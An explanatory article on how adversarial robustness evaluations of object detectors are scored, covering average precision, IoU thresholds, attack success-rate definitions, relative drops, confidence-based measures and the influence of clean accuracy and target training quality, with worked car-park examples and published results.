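# Baseline strength and reporting in adversarial robustness evaluations of object detectors

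## How an attack on an object detector is scored

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class label ("car", "person") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars use detectors to find traffic signs, and surveillance systems use them to find intruders. An adversarial attack alters the image, or the scene in front of the camera, so that the detector returns an incorrect list.

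An adversarial evaluation measures how much an attack lowers a detector's score. The evaluator runs the detector on a set of test images, runs it again on attacked versions of the same images, and compares the two scores. The trained detector being tested is called the target detector, and its score without any attack is its clean accuracy. Both scores depend on every step from image capture to score calculation, and most of those steps have settings that someone has to choose.

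### From photograph to boxes

Suppose a drone photographs a car park with four cars in it. The photograph's native resolution, the pixel size at which the camera captured it, may be several thousand pixels across. Many detectors take much smaller images. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared attacks on three families of detectors, using images 416 pixels square for YOLOv3 and 600 pixels square for Faster R-CNN. So software first shrinks the photograph, or cuts it into smaller, often overlapping images, runs the detector on each and merges the boxes (tiling). The choice matters a good deal for small objects. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to a width of 416, a car 60 pixels long becomes about 6 pixels long.

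The network then produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects. Each candidate has a position and size, a probability that it contains any object (its "objectness") and a probability for each class. Two filters shorten the list. A confidence threshold discards candidates with low scores. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates. Within each class, it keeps the box with the highest score and discards the others that overlap it by more than a set amount. Some newer detectors lack this second filter. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that DETR and related transformer-based designs predict their final boxes directly. These detectors therefore lack the step targeted by attacks that disrupt duplicate removal.

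Scoring compares the surviving boxes with true boxes drawn by human annotators. Agreement is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box that is the right size but a third of a car's length too far forward has an IoU of 0.5, the usual threshold for a correct detection. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, sets out the rules of PASCAL VOC, a competition whose conventions many later studies adopted. A detection is correct if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5. Matching starts with the most confident box, and each true object can match only one box, so five boxes on one car count as one correct detection and four false ones. A true object without a match is a miss.

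### Average precision on four cars

Two quantities summarise the matches. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Both change with the confidence threshold, since a lower threshold lets in more true boxes and usually more false ones too. Average precision (AP) avoids picking a threshold. It ranks all boxes of one class by confidence, goes down the list computing precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Before taking the area, the standard procedure replaces each precision value with the highest one found at that recall or any greater recall, which smooths out the zigzags:

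$$AP = \sum_k (r_k - r_{k-1})\, \max_{r \ge r_k} p(r)$$

Here $r_k$ is recall after the $k$-th correct box and $p(r)$ is precision at recall $r$. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

Suppose the detector finds all four cars in the car park, with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and also puts a box on a shadow with confidence 0.20. Precision is 1 at every step until recall reaches 1, so AP is 1.00. The box on the shadow doesn't lower AP because it ranks below all four cars.

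Now an attack hides the fourth car. Recall climbs to 0.75 with perfect precision and stops there, so AP is 0.75.

A different attack leaves the detections of all four cars unchanged and adds two false ones, with confidences 0.93 and 0.92. The top-ranked car still has precision 1. At the fourth car, four of the six boxes so far are correct, so precision is 0.67, and smoothing raises the second and third cars to the same value. AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.67, again 0.75.

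| What happened | Boxes in order of confidence | AP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | car 0.95, car 0.90, car 0.80, car 0.70, false 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Fourth car hidden | car 0.95, car 0.90, car 0.80, false 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Two false cars added | car 0.95, false 0.93, false 0.92, car 0.90, car 0.80, car 0.70, false 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Fourth box pushed below IoU 0.5 | car 0.95, car 0.90, car 0.80, false 0.70, false 0.20 | 0.75 |

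A driver would care very much which of these had happened, and the AP is the same for all three attacks.

How far AP falls also depends on the rank of the box that the attack shifts. If the attack shifts the most confident box instead of the fourth, the top-ranked box is false, precision never exceeds 0.75 and AP drops to 0.56. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak et al., 2022) shows the same effect with ten predictions, one of which is false. AP is 0.81 if the false prediction ranks first and 0.90 if it ranks last.

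AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their values. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates that AP stays the same when the confidences change but the ranking does not, and when false boxes are added below the last correct one. An attack that lowered the scores of the four cars to 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 would therefore leave AP at 1.00, although a system that discards everything under 0.5 would no longer report any cars. An attack that instead added a hundred false cars at confidence 0.3 would also leave AP at 1.00. False boxes do lower AP when they rank above correct ones. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) tested the detector YOLOv9-E on a set that included 3,772 images with no annotated objects, and found that capping the scores of boxes in those images at 0.3 raised mAP from 50.2 to 54.5.

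The evaluator's own confidence threshold can instead make an attack look weaker than it is. At a threshold of 0.75, the clean detector already misses the fourth car, so its clean AP is 0.75 and an attack that hides that car appears to have no effect. Benchmarks normally use very low thresholds because AP hardly penalises the extra boxes. Systems in use need a higher threshold, but AP doesn't show where to set it. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) cites an online detector of the time that discarded every box scoring under 0.8.

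### Several scores under one name

AP can be calculated in several ways. PASCAL VOC originally read precision off the curve at 11 evenly spaced recall values and switched in 2010 to using every data point. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs that has become the other standard benchmark, uses 101 recall values. In the car park example, the 101-point version gives 0.752 for both the hidden car and the added false cars. The 11-point version gives 0.727 for the hidden car and 0.758 for the false cars, which makes hiding a car look like the stronger attack.

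The IoU threshold makes a larger difference. VOC uses only 0.5. COCO's main score averages over classes and ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, according to *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018). Suppose an attack shifts the fourth car's box until its IoU is 0.62, while the other three boxes fit almost perfectly. At a threshold of 0.5, AP is still 1.00. Under COCO's average, the shifted box passes at three thresholds and fails at seven, so AP falls to 0.825. A study of box-shifting attacks that reports only the 0.5 score could miss most of the effect.

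COCO's evaluation code has default limits of 1, 10 and 100 boxes per image. If an attack makes the detector report many false cars with high confidence, correct detections of real cars can fall outside these limits and not be counted.

Papers define mAP differently, so two of them can report quite different mAP values for the same detector on the same images. Nguyen and colleagues use "AP" for the average over classes at one IoU threshold and "mAP" for the average over thresholds. In this text, mAP means the average over classes at whatever IoU threshold the study states.

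### What counts as success

For an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole image, the question hardly comes up. The attack succeeds if the label changes, or if it changes to the one the attacker wanted. A detector's output is a list of no fixed length, and it can go wrong in several ways, some of them at once:

- Hiding (also "vanishing"): the detector no longer reports an object that is there.
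- Mislabelling: the box stays in place and its class changes, so that a stop sign becomes an umbrella.
- Inventing (also "fabrication"): the detector reports objects that do not exist.
- Shifting: the box moves or changes size until it no longer fits the object.

Many attacks don't aim for any particular one of these outcomes and only push up the detector's training error, so the result varies from image to image. Chow and colleagues ran one untargeted attack on four photographs. In one, the detector missed both cats and reported nothing. In the other three, it missed the real objects and reported false ones.

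The ambiguity in the toy example also appears in real measurements. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini et al., 2026) applied variants of one attack to a YOLOv3 detector with a clean mAP of 78.72. The hiding variant reduced mAP to 17.22, and a mislabelling variant, which pushed each object towards its least likely class, reduced it to 16.44. A reader couldn't tell from these two scores alone which variant made the detector miss objects and which made it find them but mislabel them.

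Winter and colleagues propose two further scores to separate the cases. One is AP with all classes merged into one, so that a wrong label is not penalised. The other is the share of true objects that the detector both finds and names correctly. A mislabelling attack should lower the second score more than the first. When they ran one such attack, EBAD, on YOLOv3, the merged-class AP fell by 19.5% of its clean value and the share of correctly named objects by 51.0%. The scores separate the cases only partially, because the second divides by all true objects, including those the detector missed, so a pure hiding attack lowers it too. It should therefore be read alongside the merged-class AP.

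Counting errors directly is a simpler option. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, note that a fall in mAP combines missed targets, false alarms and displaced boxes, and they also report the miss rate and the number of false alarms per image. In their test of two older attacks on a ship detector, DPatch lowered mAP (at IoU 0.5) to 90.4 and RobustDPatch lowered it only to 92.2, so DPatch is the stronger attack by mAP. But under RobustDPatch the detector missed more ships (8.7% against 6.5%) and raised nearly three times as many false alarms per image (0.143 against 0.052). The test used only 100 images, and the 1.8-point gap in mAP could well be noise. The reversal is still plausible, since counts of misses and false alarms normally depend on a confidence threshold and mAP mostly does not.

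Many papers also report an attack success rate, which is the share of objects or images on which the attack achieves its aim. The exact definition depends on that aim and often differs between papers.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Attacks come in two main forms. A whole-image perturbation changes most or all pixels by amounts too small to notice easily. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to part of the image and optimised to mislead the detector. An attacker can print the patch and stick it on an object or wear it on a shirt.

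The perturbation budget, often written ε, limits the strength of a whole-image attack. The most common version caps the change to any single pixel value. Chow and colleagues report a largest change of 0.031 for their own attack on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Papers use ε differently, so two attacks with the same ε are not always comparable. Winter and colleagues found that ε is a strict limit on the finished image in EBAD but a limit on each optimisation step in CAA, while a third attack, OSFD, changed pixels by as much as 7 when run with ε = 5. The largest pixel change also doesn't track visibility very well. OSFD had the smallest maximum change of any attack they tested, yet it scored 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, against 0.11 for EBAD at ε = 10.

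An attacker can usually set the pixels in a patch to any value, but the patch's size, shape and position are limited. Even a blank patch hides part of the object, so some studies also test an unoptimised patch as a control.

The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much as the budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and says the main reason to study such attacks is to test against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, except perhaps its answers to queries, and grey-box attacks fall in between. One common black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises the perturbation on a model they have and then tries it on the target. Transfer attacks can be far weaker than white-box attacks, so a detector tested only against them can look robust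 when it isn't. In the tests by Chow and colleagues, the detector SSD300 had a clean mAP of 76.11. Their attack reduced it to 0.86 when they optimised it on SSD300 itself, but only to 75.80 when they optimised it on Faster R-CNN and transferred it.

An evaluation that gives the attacker white-box access only to the network can also be misleading if the system has other parts, such as a resizing step or a filter meant to remove perturbations. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the whole system, including the defence.

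### Choices made before any attack

By the time an evaluator runs the first attack, a good part of the result is already settled. The choices are these:

- The target detector, including its version and the code that runs it.
- Its training: on which images, for how long, and with what clean accuracy at the end.
- The input size, and whether large images reach the detector by shrinking or by tiling.
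- The thresholds: IoU for a correct match, confidence for keeping a box, and overlap for removing duplicates.
- The test images. Chow and colleagues used entire test sets, and the same YOLOv3 design had a clean mAP of 83.43 on VOC and 54.16 on COCO. Random elements belong here too. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) places patches at random on about half of the people in its test images and fixes the random seed, so that two runs differ only in what is printed on the patch.
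- The score. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of a defence for detectors that look for cars in aerial images, reports AP in its main results, where false alarms matter, and elsewhere the detector's average confidence on the true cars, as a more direct measure of whether the patch worked. An attack that lowers every confidence and leaves the ranking intact would show up in the second number and not in the first.

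## Clean accuracy and the measures built on it

Suppose the same attack reduces detector A's mAP from a clean value of 80 to 40, and detector B's from 50 to 30. Which detector is more robust?

Suppose an attack lowers detector A's score from 80 to 40 and detector B's from 50 to 30. A is more robust by score under attack, but B is more robust by absolute drop, because it lost 20 points and A lost 40. B also does better on relative drop, which is the points lost divided by the clean score, at 40% against A's 50%. The two drops can also rank the detectors differently. If a second attack also lowers A to 40 but lowers B from 50 to 22, B still loses fewer points than A (28 against 40) but a larger share of its clean score (56% against 50%).

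| | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, either attack | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Detector B, first attack | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Detector B, second attack | 50 | 22 | 28 | 56% |

### Points lost and shares lost

A detector's score under attack depends on both its clean accuracy and how much the attack lowers it, so a detector can lead on this measure just because it started higher. When Winter and colleagues tested Phantom Sponges, an attack that floods a detector with false boxes, the relative drop was 19.1% for YOLOX and 16.0% for YOLOv3. YOLOX looks more vulnerable by that measure, but it started at 87.5 and YOLOv3 at 75.8. Under attack, YOLOX therefore still scored about 70.8 and YOLOv3 about 63.7, which makes YOLOX the better choice for anyone who has to run one of them under that attack.

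The absolute drop has a different problem. It can't exceed the clean score, so a poor detector never shows a large drop, however easy it is to attack. Under a very strong attack, the drop nearly equals the clean score. In the 2020 tests by Chow and colleagues, one untargeted white-box attack took five detectors with clean mAPs between 67.37 and 83.43 on VOC down to between 0.43 and 2.64. The most accurate, a YOLOv3, lost 82.87 points, and the least accurate, Faster R-CNN, lost 64.73. The drops for the other three fall in between, in the order of their clean scores. Ranking these detectors by absolute drop would make the most accurate one look the most vulnerable, even though all five failed almost completely.

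The relative drop is the usual correction. Nguyen and colleagues chose it for their survey because different releases of the same pretrained detector can have different clean scores, and dividing by the clean score puts them on a common scale:

$$\text{relative drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{mAP under attack}}{\text{clean mAP}}$$

The percentage drop has to be calculated from the attacked detector's own clean score. In the survey's results for Faster R-CNN, which had a clean mAP of 58.10, two attacks each reduce the score to 45.00, yet the printed drops are 14.77% and 22.55%. The second figure is correct. Dividing by 52.80, the clean score of the survey's other main detector, YOLOv3, gives the first. The error may have arisen this way, but readers can spot it only because the survey prints the clean scores.

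Different measures of robustness sometimes favor the same detector. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an ordinary Faster R-CNN, which fell from 30.2 mAP to 0.18 under attack, with a version trained to resist attacks, which fell from 19.8 to 6.2. The second detector has a higher mAP under attack, loses fewer points (13.6 against 30.0) and loses a smaller share of its clean mAP (69% against 99%). Its clean mAP is also 10.4 points lower, which none of these three measures shows on its own.

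### The floor effect

Relative drops become unreliable when the clean score is close to zero. A detector that falls from 2.0 mAP to 0.2 has a relative drop of 90%, but it has lost only 1.8 points and could hardly detect anything before the attack.

Noise makes this worse. Suppose the choice of test images could shift each score by up to one point in either direction. For detector A, which falls from 80 to 40, the relative drop would be between about 48% and 52%. For a detector that falls from 4 to 2, it could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. Some published evaluations do start from low scores, including one on overhead imagery with clean scores near zero.

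A milder form of the effect can appear within a single detector's results. Nguyen and colleagues split their mAP drops by object size and found the largest drops on small objects. For older designs such as Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, the drop was 10 to 20 percentage points greater for small objects than for larger ones. But detectors usually have their lowest clean scores on small objects, so losing the same number of points gives a larger relative drop. Small objects are probably also easier to attack, since they give the detector fewer pixels to work with. A reader would need the clean score for each size to tell how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from dividing by a lower clean score.

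### What a success rate counts

In some papers, attack success rate (ASR) is the relative drop in a score rather than the share of objects on which the attack worked. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests physical attacks in a driving simulator, defines ASR as one minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score, for whichever score the evaluator has chosen. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports a success rate of 91.19% for an attack that lowered a detector's mAP from 33.26 to 2.93, which is the same calculation.

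Chow and colleagues do count objects, and they use a separate definition for each aim:

- For a hiding attack, ASR is the share of objects detected on the clean image that no box covers on the attacked image. The class label plays no part, so an object that the detector still finds but mislabels doesn't count as hidden.
- For an inventing attack, it's the share of images in which the detector returns more boxes than before. One extra box is enough. An attack that removes three real cars and adds three false ones would score zero.
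- For a mislabelling attack, it's the share of initially detected objects that keep their box but now carry the label the attacker wanted.

The hiding and mislabelling definitions divide by the number of objects that the detector found before the attack, rather than by all the objects present. The choice of denominator matters a great deal when detectors differ in clean accuracy. Suppose a test set contains 100 cars. Detector A finds 80 of them before the attack and 40 after it, while detector B finds 50 before and 30 after. The attack has hidden 50% of the cars that A found and 40% of the cars that B found. If a paper instead divides by all 100 cars and counts every car that the detector misses under attack, the success rate is 60% for A and 70% for B. The ranking reverses because this calculation counts the 50 cars that B never found as successes for the attack.

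Dividing by the number of detected objects is fairer, but it doesn't fully remove the influence of clean accuracy. The 50 cars that B finds are likely to be the large, clear ones, whereas A's 80 include some that are small or half hidden. If small objects are easier to attack, B looks more robust than it would on A's cars. An evaluator could check this by also reporting the attack's success rate on the cars that both detectors found.

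The four-car photograph shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose the detector finds all four cars in every image, and the confidence threshold is 0.5, which removes the false box on the shadow. One attack hides three of the four cars in each image. Another leaves the four car detections unchanged but adds two false boxes that rank just below the most confident real car.

| What the success rate measures | Three cars hidden | Two false cars added |
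|---|---|---|
| Detected objects that no box covers any more (Chow and colleagues, hiding) | 75% | 0% |
| Images with more boxes than before (Chow and colleagues, inventing) | 0% | 100% |
| Images with no boxes left at all | 0% | 0% |
| Relative drop in AP (Lian and colleagues) | 75% | 25% |
| Relative drop in recall (Lian and colleagues) | 75% | 0% |

The third definition has been used in practice. Nguyen and colleagues cite a hiding attack whose developers counted an image as a success only if the attack removed every box in it.

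Winter and colleagues collected further definitions from the papers behind individual attacks. EBAD, a mislabelling attack, counts as successful if the chosen object receives the target label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. For ASC, a hiding attack, a detection counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a threshold that varies by detector. For ShiftAttack, which moves boxes off their objects, an object counts as successfully attacked only if no correct box remains on it and a false box with the same label still overlaps it sufficiently.

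EBAD and ShiftAttack define success so differently that a 70% success rate for one is hardly comparable to a 70% success rate for the other. Even under a single definition, the rate changes with the confidence threshold. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), conditional attack success against the detector YOLO11s rose from 67.2% at a threshold of 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7. Winter and colleagues conclude that success rates make direct comparison between papers impossible, and Nguyen and colleagues left them out of their experiments for the same reason. Success rates are still informative within one paper, where every attack faces the same definition and threshold, and they can distinguish hiding objects from inventing them, which mAP can't.

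### Falls in confidence

Some studies measure how far the detector's confidence falls instead of counting detections. This approach is common in work on aerial images of cars, and much of it goes back to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021). They printed adversarial patches, put them on or around real cars, and filmed the cars from a drone and a tenth-floor balcony. The attack aimed to lower the objectness score of a YOLOv3 detector with a clean mAP of 0.50.

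For digital tests, in which software pastes the patch into existing photographs, Du and colleagues defined the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). They first ran the detector on the unaltered photographs, kept the boxes with an objectness of at least 0.5, and removed false detections by hand. For each remaining car, they then looked in the patched photograph for the highest-scoring box that overlapped the original one, however low its score. With $s_i$ for the objectness of car $i$ before the patch, $\tilde{s}_i$ for its objectness afterwards and $n$ for the number of cars,

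$$AORR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i - \tilde{s}_i}{s_i}$$

This is a relative drop for each car, averaged over cars. Unlike AP, it changes when an attack lowers every car's score without changing the ranking.

But AORR doesn't measure how many cars the detector would miss. A system with a threshold of 0.5 still reports a car whose objectness falls from 0.95 to 0.55, a reduction of 42%, but misses one whose objectness falls from 0.55 to 0.45, a reduction of only 18%. AORR also doesn't count false detections, and it excludes every car that the detector missed or barely detected to begin with. The AORR of a detector with poor clean accuracy is therefore based on the minority of cars it detected well. The average confidence in *ARMOR* covers all the annotated cars, so its figures aren't directly comparable with AORR.

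It is hard to film the same frame outdoors with and without a patch, so Du and colleagues used the objectness score ratio (OSR) for their outdoor tests. This is a car's average objectness over the frames with the patch divided by its average over the frames without it. A lower ratio means a stronger attack. Ratios ranged from 0.197 to 0.748, depending on the car, the light and the type of patch. At the upper end, a car with a clean objectness of 0.9 would still score about 0.67, and most systems would report it. Du and colleagues therefore added a third measure, the normalised detection rate, which compares how often the car's objectness exceeds a given threshold with and without the patch. This is closer to what a user cares about, but a paper that uses it has to state the threshold.

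Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital tests with the same kind of detector and reported mAP next to AORR. They argue that AORR suits the attack because it tracks the score the patch was optimised to lower, whereas mAP also depends on thresholds, duplicate removal and box positions. Their main result is an AORR of 85.51%, for a patch laid on the ground around the car. Their outdoor figures are those of Du and colleagues, so there is still only one set of physical measurements.

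The two measures lead to different conclusions on one of the paper's main questions. Woo and Lee trained each patch twice, once with simulated rain, fog, snow and other weather and once without. Clean mAP was 56.22.

| Patch position | Trained with weather? | AORR | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | No | 72.59% | 5.98 |
| On the roof | Yes | 53.76% | 4.10 |
| Around the car | No | 85.51% | 7.46 |
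| Around the car | Yes | 79.37% | 4.93 |
| Two sides only | No | 67.43% | 10.85 |
| Two sides only | Yes | 66.46% | 5.54 |

Training with weather makes the patch weaker by AORR but stronger by mAP in all three positions. Woo and Lee conclude from the AORR results that it doesn't help. The patch with the lowest AORR in the table also leaves the lowest mAP. The same reversal appears when Woo and Lee add weather to the test images.

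Woo and Lee describe the two measures as consistent, and they broadly are, since every optimised patch does severe damage by either one. The differences in mAP are also only a few points, near the bottom of the scale. Still, a reversal in every pair is hard to explain by chance alone. The patches trained with weather may cause more false or displaced boxes, which lower mAP but don't affect AORR. The paper doesn't report false alarms separately, so this explanation is a guess.

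The two percentages are also on quite different scales. In the same tests, a random, unoptimised pattern on the roof gave an AORR of 29% but lowered mAP from 56.22 to 20.01, a relative drop of 64%. A reader who mistook AORR for a drop in accuracy would underestimate the pattern's effect on accuracy by more than half.

### Comparing a detector with its expected score

A more ambitious approach is to predict a detector's score under difficult conditions from its clean accuracy, then measure how far its actual score departs from that prediction. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to natural shifts, meaning changes in the images that no attacker designed. Its dataset contains 6,782 pictures of the usual COCO objects in unusual forms, such as sketches, cartoons, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. Detectors that scored higher on ordinary COCO images tended to score higher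 on these pictures too, so a new detector could look more robust only because it was a better detector in general.

To remove that effect, they fitted a straight line to the results of 11 older detectors. The line predicts that a detector will keep 45% of its ordinary mAP on the shifted pictures. Effective robustness is the distance above or below that prediction:

$$ER = \text{mAP}_{\text{shifted}} - 0.45 \times \text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}$$

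A Faster R-CNN with a clean mAP of 37.4 had a shifted score of 16.4. The line predicts 16.8, so the detector's effective robustness is about −0.4. Training the same detector on images with altered artistic styles raised its shifted score to 20.4 and its effective robustness to +4.12. Clean accuracy can't account for this improvement, since clean mAP fell slightly, to 36.1.

The formula has no constant term, which ties it closely to the relative drop. Writing $c$ for the clean score and $d$ for the relative drop as a fraction, it becomes

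$$ER = c\,(0.55 - d)$$

Effective robustness is positive when the relative drop is below 55% and negative when it is above. The clean score affects only the magnitude. For example, with a relative drop of 50%, a detector with a clean mAP of 80 gets +4 and one with a clean mAP of 40 gets +2. This version of effective robustness therefore adds little to the relative drop beyond a reference point, which is how much older detectors typically lose.

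The reference point is still useful. Mao and colleagues tested RobustDet, a method of training detectors to withstand attacks, and reported that the resulting detector generalises poorly to the shifted pictures. Its shifted mAP was 13.7, against 18.7 for an ordinary detector of the same type. But its clean mAP was also lower, at 31.0 against 42.0, and the two effective robustness values are almost identical, at −0.28 and −0.18. The lower clean mAP therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap on the shifted pictures.

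Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the same measure "can be readily adapted" to attacks by fitting a line that predicts the score under attack from the clean score. This works only if the two scores are linearly related, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Accuracy under a weak attack seems to be related to clean accuracy. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested many detectors on COCO against FGSM, an attack that changes every pixel once, in whichever direction increases the detector's error. For most of them, the score under attack rose with the clean score. Against the much stronger attack of Chow and colleagues, the relationship disappears. All five detectors ended below 3 mAP on VOC, so a line fitted to their clean and attacked scores would be almost flat and of no use for prediction. Faster R-CNN had the lowest clean score and the highest score under attack.

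Older work on image classifiers found that robustness can rise or fall with clean accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that accuracy under FGSM correlated strongly with clean accuracy, although networks with more than 85% clean accuracy still differed by as much as 22 points under attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers and found that smaller changes to the image tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones. On one of its fitted curves, going from 60% to 80% accuracy cuts the necessary change by about 70%. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the first study fixed the size of the change and measured accuracy, while the second used attacks that nearly always succeed and measured the size of the change. But they show that the slope, and even the sign, of the relationship between clean accuracy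 and robustness can depend on the attack and on what the evaluator measures.

Natural shifts and attacks also differ in kind. COCO-O tests every detector on the same images, whereas a white-box attack makes a new set for each detector. With a transfer attack, the evaluator can use one set of attacked images for every detector, but the detectors used to make the images are then at a disadvantage. In Winter and colleagues' results for EBAD, for example, FCOS and Faster R-CNN had nearly the same clean mAP, 78.9 and 79.3. Under a version of EBAD built with access to YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, FCOS kept about 48 points and Faster R-CNN about 22. On a plot of attacked against clean scores, Faster R-CNN would sit far below FCOS, mostly because the attack had access to it.

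Effective robustness can therefore be applied to attacks, but only under fairly narrow conditions. All the detectors have to face the same attacked images, none of them can have been used to make those images, and the attack has to be weak enough to leave a spread of scores. The evaluator also needs a good number of detectors and has to fit a new line for each attack, because the 45% figure describes sketches and cartoons and doesn't apply to a patch on a car roof.

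### Which measure for which question

The first three measures (score under attack, absolute drop and relative drop) all rank attacks in the same order by the damage they do to one detector's mAP, because the clean score is the same for every attack. Their rankings can differ only when the comparison involves different detectors or different test images.

The score under attack is the most useful measure for someone choosing a detector that they expect to be attacked, since it's the accuracy they would get. The relative drop is better for comparing how well designs resist an attack, provided that their clean scores are reasonably high. When clean scores are close to zero, the absolute drop is less misleading. Object-level success rates are suited to studying one kind of failure, such as cars that disappear, and confidence measures are suited to developing attacks and defences because they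 can show a change before any detection flips.

None of these measures can be interpreted without the clean score. A relative drop of 50% could mean a fall from 80 to 40 or from 4 to 2, and neither score can be recovered from the percentage alone. If a paper reports the clean score and the score under attack, readers can calculate the absolute and relative drops and, given enough detectors, fit a line. Object-level success rates and AORR also require the number of objects the detector found before the attack, which is their denominator.

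The clean score also has to come from the same images under the same conditions as the attacked score. In Woo and Lee's tests, simulated weather alone lowered clean mAP from 56.22 to 34.15, and the strongest patch in that weather lowered mAP further, to 6.38. That is a relative drop of 81% from the clean score in the same weather. Using the clean score from good weather would raise the figure to 89%, because it would count the loss caused by the weather as part of the patch's effect.

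## How well the target detector was trained

A low clean score can come from difficult images or from a poorly trained detector. Difficult images lower scores for everyone who uses them, but a poorly trained detector may fail under attack for reasons that wouldn't apply to a better one.

For a target detector's failures to be informative, its training images should resemble the test images, its developers should have tuned it adequately, and its score on unattacked images should be close to what others reach on the same data. None of these criteria has an agreed cut-off. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, looked for targets that were reasonably well trained and suited to the circumstances, and admitted that this standard was vague and subjective.

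### Training data, tuning and outside scores

A detector trained on mismatched data can lose a third of its accuracy or more. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) trained three detector designs twice, once on aerial photographs of New Zealand and once on computer-rendered scenes. On test photographs, the detectors trained on photographs reached an AP of 80 to 96, while those trained on rendered scenes reached only 49 to 64, despite scoring above 99 on test images from the same renderer. The photographic training set was four times as large, but more than nine-tenths of the photographs in the collection show no vehicles, so size probably isn't the main reason for the gap.

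Mismatch can also make a detector fragile while its clean score still looks good. The detectors trained on rendered scenes scored 79 to 98 on images from a second, more realistic renderer, Blender. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues then covered the vehicles with random textures that nobody had optimised to fool anything. AP fell by less than one point on images from the original renderer and by 14 to 18 points on the Blender images. An evaluator who tested an optimised texture only on the Blender images could easily credit the optimisation with damage that almost any repainting would have caused. (The two renderers also draw the same texture differently, which may explain part of this.)

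Tuning is harder to judge from outside. Developers choose how many training steps to run and how much each step can change the network, and settings that suit one dataset can be poor for another. A plot of the detector's score during training helps because it shows whether the score was still rising at the end. Developers should also use images outside the test set to choose the final version of the detector, or its clean score will be slightly too high.

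Comparing a detector's score with other people's also requires using the same IoU thresholds. The ship detector that Zhang and colleagues call a strong baseline has a clean mAP of 96.7 at a threshold of 0.5, but 69.1 when averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

### How a weak target biases the result

The detector from the earlier example gives the four cars in the car park confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and gives its one false box 0.20. If an attack lowers each car's confidence by 0.15 and the confidence threshold is 0.5, the detector still reports all four cars, and AP stays at 1.00.

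A less well-trained detector might give the cars scores of 0.85, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40 and also have false boxes at 0.48 and 0.44. It reports three cars before the attack and one afterwards, a success rate of 67%. AP also falls, from 0.92 to 0.75, because three cars now rank below a false box, up from one before the attack. The attack was as strong as it was against the first detector, but the second detector's car scores had less margin over the threshold and over the scores of its false boxes.

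A still weaker detector biases the result the other way. If it gives the cars scores of 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, it reports none of them even without an attack. The attack then removes no cars, and a success rate that divides by the number of cars found is undefined. A weak target can therefore make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is, depending on how weak the target is and which measure the evaluator uses.

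Both effects appear in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026). Shrestha, Mahima and Perera optimised printable patterns for vehicle roofs and tested them in simulated aerial images against four detectors and several segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of drawing boxes. They count an attack as successful only on vehicles that the model found in the clean image. One segmentation model takes a text prompt, and with the prompt "a vehicle seen from above" it found no vehicles. They report the attack's success rate on that model as undefined, because a rate of zero would suggest that the model had resisted the attack.

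The largest effect in their main comparison was on DeepLabv3, a segmentation model that found only 27% of the 2,534 vehicle views in the test set to begin with. One of the optimised patterns made it lose 77% of those. Another model, FCN, found at least 85% of the views and lost 19% of them. DeepLabv3 was also more sensitive to having anything on the roof, since an unoptimised decal of the same size made it lose 17% of the vehicles it had found, compared with 1% for FCN.

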